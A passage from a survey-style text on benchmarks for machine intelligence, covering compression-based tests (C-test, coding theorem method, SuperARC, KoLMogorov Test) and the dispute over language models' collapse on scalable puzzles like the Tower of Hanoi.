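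The interface may also have handicapped people, as a conventional intelligence test would have handicapped Stephen Hawking. The project avoided ordinary grids because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction, and a program might have built-in geometry. This seems fair to other kinds of agent, but it removed something people normally rely on. People also had to remember the results of their moves, while the program stored everything in its table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't think the environments were biased against people, and say one could even argue that they favored people. The trial used only one human interface, so it can't settle whether that interface put people at a disadvantage.

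The comparison was also uneven because the researchers had tuned the Q-learning program on huge numbers of similar environments, while the people had no practice. The researchers acknowledge that this favoured the program. A fairer trial would have used untuned settings or given people time to practise.

The measure itself could be wrong if success averaged over computer-generated environments is not what we mean by intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put much of the blame on the universal distribution, which favours simple environments and, in their view, makes rich interaction impossible even in complex ones. But the prototype is weak evidence against Legg and Hutter's formula, because it used one exercise of each size instead of sampling sizes by complexity and did not generate its environments with a universal programming language.

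It is also possible that people really are not much better than Q-learning at following arbitrary patterns on a handful of cells, which would be little evidence about intelligence in general. The trial did not vary the interface, the program's tuning or the kind of environment, so it cannot separate these explanations. I think the tuning and the arbitrary patterns are enough to make a tie unsurprising, even if the approach as a whole is sound.

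### Putting other agents into the test

Before the trial, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had pointed out that the test lacked other agents. They cite a study in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills for dealing with the physical world, but the children had better social skills. If human intelligence evolved largely through dealing with other people, a test without other agents omits much of what makes people intelligent. Random sampling would almost never produce an environment with an intelligent being in it, because the program for one would be extremely long. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore suggested measuring agents alone first, then placing agents of similar ability together in environments where they have to compete or cooperate.

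After the trial, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues called for environments that react more to the agent, reward social ability and let the agent build on earlier knowledge. Researchers on the project also proposed the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, which favours environments like those evolution might produce, full of other agents. Nobody can compute this distribution, so they suggested building an approximation in stages, where the agents that pass the tests at each level become part of the environments at the next.

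This would let the test keep getting harder without people, but it brings back the need for a population. The difficulty of an environment with an opponent depends on the opponent, so it no longer follows from a short description of the rules. The designers' choice of the first agents could also influence every later level. If those agents all rely on the same trick, agents at the next level may succeed by learning to beat it, and scores would rise without any gain in general ability.

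The project's publications include experiments on competition and cooperation from 2012, and *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) also covers the subject. That year, the researchers were still developing prototypes to restore the adaptive difficulty and reactive agents that the first one had left out. They considered it an open question whether a universal test was possible. Hernández-Orallo's later OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, takes a different approach to describing AI systems. It sets out 14 abilities that may occur separately, so a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

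## Tests that ask for the shortest program

In 1998, before he turned to interactive environments, Hernández-Orallo introduced a simpler test, the *C-test*, in which the subject only has to continue a series of letters. Its items look like those in an IQ test, but their difficulty depends on the length of the shortest program that produces the series, not on how many people fail them. The measure includes a penalty for the time the program takes, which makes the value computable.

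The series a, d, g, j continues with m, and a program for it needs only a starting letter and a step of three. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it interleaves one series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) with another that skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). This series needs a longer program, so it counts as harder. Hernández-Orallo also wanted each series to have one explanation that was clearly simpler than any other, so that the right answer would not be subjective.

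A tester can keep making such items harder by using longer programs. But the answer to each item is a single letter, which a subject may guess or reach by the wrong rule. Later tests ask for the program itself, which must reproduce the whole series.

### Why a short program counts as evidence of understanding

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that tests for any kind of subject should rest on algorithmic information theory and *two-part compression*. The first part of the compressed file contains a rule, and the second lists the exceptions. Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places. A program of perhaps 60 bits prints the alternating string, and each exception's position takes about 10 bits, so the total is about 160 bits. A more elaborate rule that covered some of the exceptions would be worth using only if it saved more bits than it added. The shortest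 two-part description therefore separates what is regular in the data from what is accidental.

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, sees the history of science in much the same way. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes how people recorded the positions of stars and planets, which at first looked random, and then searched for a model to explain them. The model compresses the records, and it is more useful than they are because it also gives positions that nobody has observed yet.

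This link between compression and prediction is mathematical and runs in both directions. A predictor can serve as a compressor using *arithmetic coding*, which stores each symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol. Better predictions therefore make a shorter file. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model compressing a sequence of numbers this way. The model gave the first number a probability of 0.028%, so storing it took 11.8 bits. It gave the last number, which completed a repeat of an earlier stretch, a probability of 97.2%, so storing it took 0.04 bits.

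Conversely, short programs yield predictions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives an example with sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A program that repeats 01 forever takes 6.17 bits, and one that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 takes 9.34 bits. (The lengths are fractional because a choice among three symbols takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.) Suppose a sequence begins 0, 1 and only these two programs could have produced it. Each program's probability is proportional to 2^(−length), so the difference of 3.17 bits makes the first program nine times as probable as the second. The next symbol is therefore 0 with a probability of 9/10 and 2 with a probability of 1/10.

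Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, worked out this method for all programs at once. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) cites Solomonoff's proof that on any computable sequence, the probability given to the correct next symbol approaches 1. There is also a limit on how many extra bits a predictor needs because it doesn't know the right program in advance. In the small example, the program that cycles through 0, 1 and 2 has a weight of 0.00188 among all the programs considered. A predictor that uses the whole weighted mixture therefore needs at most −log₂ 0.00188, or about 9.1, more bits for that sequence than one that knew the program from the start, however long the sequence is.

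Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, and the theory covers existing systems less fully. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes how researchers have turned language models into compressors and used compressors such as gzip to generate text, but it finds no guarantees yet for large language models. A model may therefore be good at predicting text but bad at writing short programs for sequences, or the reverse.

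Whether a system finds a short program may also be a poor measure of its understanding. A capable system may fail because the data contain too little information. Franz points out that the first few digits of π may not be enough to identify π, and that the formula came from separate knowledge of trigonometry. An unintelligent system may succeed by trying every program in order of length, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation the system used.

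Franz proposes a measure of progress that starts from this kind of exhaustive search. The tester runs every program of up to L bits for a limited time and keeps each output together with its best program, counting both length and running time. The system under test sees only the output. If the output x has a best program p* and the system finds a program p, its score on x is

r = (|x| − |p|) / (|x| − |p*|)

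If the best program for a 100-bit string is 20 bits long, a system that finds a 40-bit program saves 60 of the possible 80 bits and scores 0.75. The tester averages the scores over all the strings and raises L once the average approaches 1. A specialist system that compresses some very complex sequences but misses simple ones would do badly. The answer key is hard to compute because the number of programs grows quickly with length, from about two million of up to 20 bits to about two trillion of up to 40. Franz thinks the low levels are enough to guide research, and he doubted that any algorithm available in 2015 could compress every string at the levels then within reach.

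### Counting what small machines print

Zenil and his collaborators have used exhaustive search to estimate the complexity of short strings. Ordinary file compressors are almost useless for short strings because the compressed file must also include unpacking instructions, which can take more space than the string. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) proposed what became the *coding theorem method*, which runs many small programs and counts how often each string comes out. By the coding theorem, a string that many of the programs produce has low complexity.

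The programs are *Turing machines*, minimal computers with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n rules. Each rule has 4n + 2 options, since the machine can either write one of the two symbols, move left or right and enter one of the n states, or write a symbol and halt. That makes (4n + 2)^(2n) possible machines, or about 27 trillion for n = 5.

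Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, went through all the five-state machines. Each starts on a blank tape, and its output is the string of cells that its head has visited when it halts. Many machines are mirror images of others, and some can never halt because none of their rules tells them to, so the researchers did not have to run them all. The rest took 18 days on 25 processors. The estimated complexity of a string s is then

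CTM(s) = −log₂ (machines that halt with output s / machines that halt)

The string 1011, for example, accounted for 0.327% of the outputs, which gives it a complexity of 8.26 bits. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string shorter than 12 digits. Among the seven-digit strings, 1111111 and 0000000 came out as the simplest and 1110100 as one of the most complex, which fits most people's intuition.

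Soler-Toscano and colleagues could not wait for every machine to halt, so they stopped each one after 500 steps. Mathematicians had proved that a four-state machine still running after 107 steps will never stop, but at the time nobody had such a limit for five states, and one five-state machine was known to run for 47,176,870 steps before halting. The researchers fitted a curve to the running times and calculated that the 500-step cutoff missed about 6 × 10^(−173) of the halting machines. Their own data contradict this figure, because when they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, 50 halted after step 500, a share of roughly 10^(−8). That share is negligible for common strings, but the rarest string in the results has a share of only about 10^(−9), so the estimates for the rarest strings are less secure.

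The coding theorem method can detect patterns that frequency counts miss. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) gives the example 001101011010. The string looks random, and measures based on how often symbols or short blocks occur rate it as nearly as complex as possible. But many small machines produce it, so the method gives it a low complexity.

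### Adding up the blocks

The number of machines grows so fast that the method quickly reaches its limit. Five years after the five-state run, *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017) still put that limit at strings of 12 digits. For longer strings, Zenil and colleagues use the *block decomposition method*. They cut the string into blocks short enough to look up, add the value of each distinct block, and add log₂ of the number of times it occurs:

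BDM = Σ (CTM(block) + log₂ (number of occurrences)), summed over the distinct blocks

A program could print a block once and then repeat it, and a number n takes only about log₂ n bits to write down.

Take a 32-digit string made of four blocks, two equal and two different: 10111011, 10111011, 10111101 and 10110000. The frequencies that Soler-Toscano and colleagues report give these values:

| Block | Share of outputs | CTM value | Occurrences | log₂ of occurrences | Contribution |
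|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10111011 | 4.65 × 10^(−7) | 21.04 | 2 | 1 | 22.04 |
| 10111101 | 5.34 × 10^(−7) | 20.84 | 1 | 0 | 20.84 |
| 10110000 | 3.65 × 10^(−7) | 21.39 | 1 | 0 | 21.39 |

The total is about 64.3 bits. Counting the repeated block in full both times would give 84.3 bits, so recognising the repeat saves 20 bits. But a program could quote the string in 32 bits plus some overhead, so 64.3 bits is not a believable length for the shortest program. At most, values of this kind are useful for comparing strings.

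The sum also ignores the order of the blocks. A short loop can print a string of all 256 eight-digit blocks in counting order, from 00000000 to 11111111. If we shuffle the blocks at random, a program will usually need about 1,684 more bits to specify their order, yet the block decomposition method gives both strings the same value. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Overlapping blocks reduce it but inflate the estimates, because most digits then count several times. In their worked example, an 18-digit string that alternates between 0 and 1 gets a value of 57.6 bits.

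They describe the result as a hybrid. Within each block, the method can detect any pattern that a small machine can produce, but across blocks it detects only repetition. There it works like *Shannon entropy*, the standard measure of how unpredictable symbols are given their frequencies.

### The constant in the coding theorem

Paul Vitányi, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, regards these estimates as unproven. The coding theorem equates complexity with −log₂ of probability only up to a constant, and in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) he objects that Zenil and his collaborators mention this constant and then ignore it. The constant includes the bits needed to describe a machine that the theorem's proof uses to decode a complicated code. Vitányi expects the constant to be much larger than, say, 100 bits, while the complexities being estimated are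 below about 20 bits.

The theorem guarantees only that the error is never larger than the constant. If the error were the same for every string, it would do little harm, because the ranking of strings would stay the same. But it may differ from string to string, and the simplest and most complex blocks in the example above are only about half a bit apart. Vitányi's objection applies just as well to strings of eleven bits, though he somewhat understates the method's range when he says that it deals with strings of at most five.

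He also objects to how the group weights its machines. The probabilities of all strings must add up to at most 1, but in one version of the formula the machine numbered i has weight 1/i, and those weights add up to infinity. He concludes that the method is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands. For natural data he prefers file compressors, because he assumes such data contain few hidden mathematical patterns like the digits of π.

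In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) replies that popular compressors are a worse foundation. They detect little besides repetition, so in his view they effectively measure Shannon entropy. Vitányi had illustrated what can go wrong with a universal machine that accepts only programs written out twice, which doubles the complexity of every string. Zenil answers that such machines are artificial, and that nobody knows whether a natural choice of machine would ever cause the problem. He also argues that the different methods complement each other and that theoretical limits have discouraged useful applications for too long.

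These replies show that compressors have serious limitations too, but they don't reduce the constant. A check that avoids the coding theorem supports the method better. Zenil and colleagues report that the values based on counting agree almost perfectly with the number of instructions the Turing machines used to produce each string. For this kind of machine, the counts seem to track program length.

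The order in which short strings are ranked may depend on the kind of machine used. Soler-Toscano and colleagues found that counts from four-state machines explained 99.23% of the variation in counts from five-state machines, for strings of three to eight digits. Over all 1,832 strings that both sets of machines produced, the rank correlation was 0.93. But the two sets follow the same design, and the larger contains the smaller. Zenil and colleagues cite some agreement with cellular automata, a different model of computation, but *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which offers the coding theorem method to psychologists, states that different machines can put short strings in a different order.

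A tester can avoid much of this dispute by claiming less. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well neural networks memorise sequences, removes exact repetition from each sequence and counts the codes a standard compressor needs for the rest. It uses this count as a reproducible measure of difficulty and does not present it as Kolmogorov complexity. The count puts items in a consistent order, but that order depends on the compressor.

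### SuperARC

Zenil also leads the team behind SuperARC, a test meant to check claims that AI has reached AGI or superintelligence. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) announced the test in April 2025, and *Nature Communications* has since published the scientific paper. This account relies on the announcement, the Nautilus interview and the abstract of a talk by Zenil, not on the paper itself, and none of the three gives scores.

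The name refers to Chollet's ARC puzzles, which Zenil criticises for requiring a system to behave like a person. He wants a test of the abilities that matter in science. His team tested two of them, *abstraction* and *prediction*. Abstraction means compressing an observation to its most important features. Prediction should come from a program that generates the data, not from matching familiar patterns. The talk abstract *Why LLMs Can't Escape the Pattern-Matching Prison* describes the test as open-ended and based on algorithmic probability.

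King's College London lists the tasks as model abstraction, inverse problems and the prediction and generation of short sequences. In an inverse problem, the system is given an output and must work out what produced it. The team gave these tasks to language models including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, and gradually made the problems more complex. The models mostly failed to get beyond what the announcement calls trivial "print" solutions. For example, a system asked for a program that produces 0101010101 can answer with a command to print those digits. That program is correct, but it doesn't compress the sequence or predict how it continues. Zenil says performance fell on slightly harder problems of the same type, and he infers that the models patch together things they have seen before.

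The finding that attracted the most attention is that newer models "occasionally performed worse than their predecessors", as the announcement puts it. Some of the later coverage was less cautious. When a team compares many pairs of models, a few reversals are likely by chance, even if the newer models are better on average. According to the announcement, the reversals are a sign that developers optimise for tests centred on people. That may be right, but scores could also drop for other reasons, such as a change in how readily a model writes a program when a direct answer would do. The findings were announced in 2025 and predate models such as GPT-6 Astra.

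Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible. No computer program can meet that standard, for the same reason that no predictor can master every level of Hibbard's hierarchy. A test built on this definition can show that one system is closer to the ideal than another, but deciding how close a system must be to count as superintelligent requires a separate argument.

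To address the models' failures, the team proposes combining machine learning with *symbolic* methods, which work with explicit rules and programs. The talk abstract says the team compared language models with such a hybrid and that the comparison exposed limitations inherent in the models. In the announcement, Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, identifies the team's hybrid approach as the block decomposition method. If he is right, the team tested language models against a method it had designed to find short programs, on tasks that reward finding them. A good result for the hybrid would then show that the method works as designed, but not that general intelligence requires symbolic methods. Zenil also has a commercial interest as the founder of Oxford Immune Algorithmics, which the announcement describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare.

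His view of language models has softened. He told Nautilus that the advocates of pure deep learning were "more right than I believed at the beginning", and that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning. He attributes recent successes on old mathematical problems to systems that connect a language model to symbolic tools. This makes his case for symbolic methods hard for outsiders to test, because he can count the failures of a language model on its own as support and credit the successes of a combined system to its symbolic part. A fair test would compare the same model with and without symbolic tools on the same tasks.

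### The KoLMogorov Test

Yoran and colleagues, at Meta and Tel Aviv University, published a similar test a month before the SuperARC announcement and made its data and results public. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model receives a sequence of numbers and tries to write the shortest program that outputs it. Running the program shows whether it is correct, so the test needs no human judge or answer key.

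One of their illustrations is a sequence of 74 numbers that begins with an arbitrary list, continues with runs that rise by 3, by 1 and by 5, and ends by repeating part of the list. Stored directly, it takes 592 bits. Gzip can't shorten it, because it detects repeated stretches but not steady rises. A language model with arithmetic coding reduces it to 416 bits, although unpacking the file also requires the model. A short program that exploits the runs by describing them takes 320 bits, 181 of them for the arbitrary list.

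The test uses a million bytes each of several kinds of data. The natural data, mostly in sequences of 128 bytes, are Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech in three formats. The synthetic data come from random programs in a small language the researchers designed, with functions that create, modify and join simple sequences. Nobody knows the shortest program for a piece of speech or DNA, but the researchers have the program that produced each synthetic sequence.

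The first measure is how often a model's program is correct. The second, for correct programs only, is the program's length divided by the length of gzip's output, so a ratio below 1 means the program is shorter. The third, the compression rate, covers every sequence and counts the full length of the original data when the program fails. A program that runs for more than five seconds also fails.

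| Data | Llama 3.1 405B correct | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o length relative to gzip | SeqCoder-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 | 0.0% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.1% |
| Speech, main features only | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 | 0.1% |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 | 0.0% |
| Text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0.0% |
| Synthetic | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% |

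The percentages for GPT-4o and Llama are weak evidence of compression. Yoran and colleagues sampled the correct programs and found that more than 95% of those for natural data simply repeated the input, like the "print" solutions in SuperARC. A score of 83.8% therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o could copy 128 numbers without a mistake. On the synthetic data, only about 20% of the correct programs were copies, so the models did find some patterns. Many errors were slips, such as repeating a number too many or too few times. Asking Llama to reason step by step made little difference, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o.

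Copying the data is sometimes the best answer, because 128 bytes of speech may contain no pattern that a program could describe in less space than the data take up. When a model copies natural data, the test therefore cannot show whether the model missed a pattern or there was none to find.

SeqCoder scored well on synthetic sequences but solved almost nothing on natural data. The researchers trained it on up to a million programs from their own generator, and the larger version then solved 92.5% of new synthetic sequences, with programs a little over half as long as gzip's output. The way program length was measured also favoured SeqCoder. It wrote its programs in the language that had generated the data, with an encoding designed for that language, while the other models wrote in Python and had their programs compressed with gzip. This is a mild version of Hibbard's problem with reference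 machines, since the choice of language favours one kind of sequence.

Yoran and colleagues argue that the test cannot saturate, because no general method can tell when a program is the shortest possible. But any fixed set of sequences has a best possible score, and results could level off near it without anyone being able to prove that they had reached it. The researchers would then switch to longer sequences. On 8-bit speech, increasing the length from 16 to 128 bytes cut Llama's share of correct programs from 47.1% to 14.2%, while gzip did better on the longer sequences, compressing them to 62% of their size, compared with 97% for the shorter ones. Longer sequences make patterns easier to detect but give a model more chances to make a mistake, so a low score on them may reflect carelessness more than a lack of insight.

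People still influence the scale. They chose speech, text and DNA as the data and Python as the language, and a program's length excludes Python's standard library. *The KoLMogorov-Test*, the public leaderboard, also lets entrants write their own decoder for compressed programs, and treats the decoder's size as negligible below 100 kilobytes. Since 100 kilobytes is a tenth of the size of the smaller data sets, an entrant could hide a good deal of the data in the decoder. To guard against this, the leaderboard calculates the compression rate both with and without the decoder's size.

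The leaderboard lists no model newer than those in the original paper, so the published results describe models from 2024 and do not measure how well current models can find short programs. Some of the leaderboard's rows also give GPT-4o's figures under Llama's name.

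## Puzzles that can be made harder without limit

Many ordinary puzzles can supply new test items indefinitely, as can the random programs behind the KoLMogorov Test's synthetic sequences. A puzzle generator needs a rule that produces new items, a parameter that sets their size, and a program that checks the answers. People still choose the puzzle but do not have to supply the scale or an answer key.

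The Tower of Hanoi is the usual example. N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to land on top of it. If L(N) is the number of moves in the shortest solution, then

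L(N) = 2 · L(N − 1) + 1, which gives L(N) = 2^N − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. A checking program tracks the disks on each peg and rejects an answer at the first illegal move.

### Apple's experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the best models of the time failed such puzzles abruptly as the size increased. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

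| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in proportion to N |
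| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

They compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

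On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but its accuracy collapsed at eight disks.

Two other findings suggested that answer length was not the only problem. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their output limits. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

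### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design. (Lawsen credits most of the writing to the AI model Claude Opus.) One objection was that models cut long answers short. In another user's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model broke off its list of moves by writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", which a checking program would count as a failure. At ten tokens (word fragments) per move, Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one.

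But the models failed well before that limit. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model whose only fault was stopping early would have listed correct moves until it stopped. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Lost in Context*, a 2026 paper, studies early stopping, which it calls "context anxiety", but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers in its Hanoi experiments. Early stopping therefore probably explains few of the failures.

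*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) got around the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth that brought them no closer to the goal. The paper attributes part of the failure to a cognitive limit. But even in short stages, solving eight disks takes at least 255 correct moves in a row, so the experiment can't show whether the model reasoned poorly or small slips added up.

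Lawsen's second objection concerned a clear mistake. Apple's River Crossing puzzles used a boat with three seats for four or more pairs, and with six or more pairs that puzzle has no solution. Apple had counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. In the replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models failed at that size, even in 2025.

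Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the 15-disk Hanoi solution. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They compared the test to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand to show that they understand the method. That is a fair reason to forbid programs, but their own experiment had shown that models fail even when they are given the method. Both this result and Lawsen's suggest that the models had more trouble carrying out the method than finding it.

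### How small errors become a collapse

Suppose a solver knows the method perfectly but makes a mistake on one move in 1,000, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing N disks is

0.999^(2^N − 1)

which is 36% for ten disks and under 2% for twelve. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. On a chart with the number of disks along the bottom, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the solver is equally good at every move throughout.

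Real errors are not quite so regular. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not fit, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule was to write the move's number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models hardly had to reason, but their accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

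Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate fits such data poorly. They propose instead that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

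accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r c²))

The table below compares this with the constant rate. I have chosen r so that both give 36% at ten disks.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 11% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 2.7% |

When errors accumulate, scores stay near perfect and then drop steeply, which is closer to what Apple found. But Claude hardly ever failed the five-disk puzzle. At a constant error rate of about 1% per move, which its first mistakes at around move 100 would suggest, it would have failed about a quarter of the time.

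The formula fitted most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths. It also does not explain some of Apple's results. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10 disks. If errors depended only on how many moves the model had made, the first one should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The shorter reasoning on larger puzzles may partly explain the difference.

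Shojaee and colleagues tested one possible source of random error by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token. The model then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice between tokens did not cause the collapse. But a model can also make errors in working out which token is most probable.

The best evidence that small errors matter comes from an experiment that corrected them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to supply one move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and accepted an answer once it had three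 more votes than any other.

If a single vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the system has a 99.9% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Without voting, its chance would be less than 10^(−455). This assumes that votes go wrong independently. Meyerson and colleagues tested this assumption by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times.

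They also found that the error rate on single moves stayed about the same as they added disks. This supports the view that larger puzzles are harder for models mainly because they take more moves. MAKER's success shows that a system can go from solving eight disks to solving twenty without a more intelligent model. It does not show that GPT-4.1 mini could have planned the solution, because people supplied the strategy and divided up the task.

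### Newer models

Later models have got further, though unevenly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi problems of increasing size without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two Hanoi levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth.

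The models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth Hanoi level but reached the sixth level in Boolean satisfiability, where the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Most of the other models failed that puzzle from the third level on. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. The largest size a model can handle in one puzzle is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in another.

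Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles get larger, and that an abrupt collapse is a sign of pattern matching. But they also note that small errors compound over many steps, and on Hanoi this would make even a solver with sound reasoning collapse abruptly. Automatic checking also depends on someone coding the rules correctly. Their published checking program for Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of either colour, although the rules allow jumps only over the opposite colour.

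Models released in 2026 do very well on some puzzles. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of mazes with a medium amount of reasoning and 15% with reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 4%, and Opus 4.7 about 30%. The paper argues that high accuracy on mazes does not imply visual planning. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

### What the size of a puzzle measures

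Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi mostly makes the solution longer. Going from ten disks to twenty doubles the number of disk positions to remember but multiplies the number of moves by about 1,000. It adds no search, because the same simple rule determines every move. It also adds little Kolmogorov complexity, because a program of a few lines can print the solution for any number of disks, and only that number has to change.

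In River Crossing, a larger puzzle can be easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent, and moving 100 pairs takes only 197 crossings. With three seats, this method doesn't work, so the solver has to search for a sequence that never breaks the rule.

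The Tower of London comes closer to measuring search. *Think Fast* (2026) uses a version with three coloured balls on pegs that hold three, two and one. The solver must reach a given arrangement in the fewest possible moves, which range from one to seven, and the harder items require looking further ahead. But three balls can sit on these pegs in only 36 ways, so the tester soon has to add balls or pegs to make the puzzle harder. Difficulty also depends on whether the instructions ask for the shortest solution. In Blocks World, a solver can quickly find a solution close to the shortest, but no known method finds the shortest quickly in every large puzzle. Lawsen noted that Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution even though the checker accepted any correct one.

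A system that can't carry out a long task without mistakes will still fail at much practical work. But an ordinary computer program can do this without any general intelligence, and small changes can make a model better at it. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, it multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

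A tester can check whether length causes a collapse by asking models for single moves from puzzles of different sizes, as Meyerson and colleagues did. *LEAD* (2026) has models write down the move and the resulting position, which separates a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the disks. If errors on single moves stay constant while scores on whole puzzles collapse, the larger puzzles test endurance. A test demands more intelligence only if it requires a more complicated method, as the complexity-graded letter series do, or success against a wider range of opponents, as Hibbard's hierarchy does.

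## Tasks with no top score: unsolved problems and games between machines

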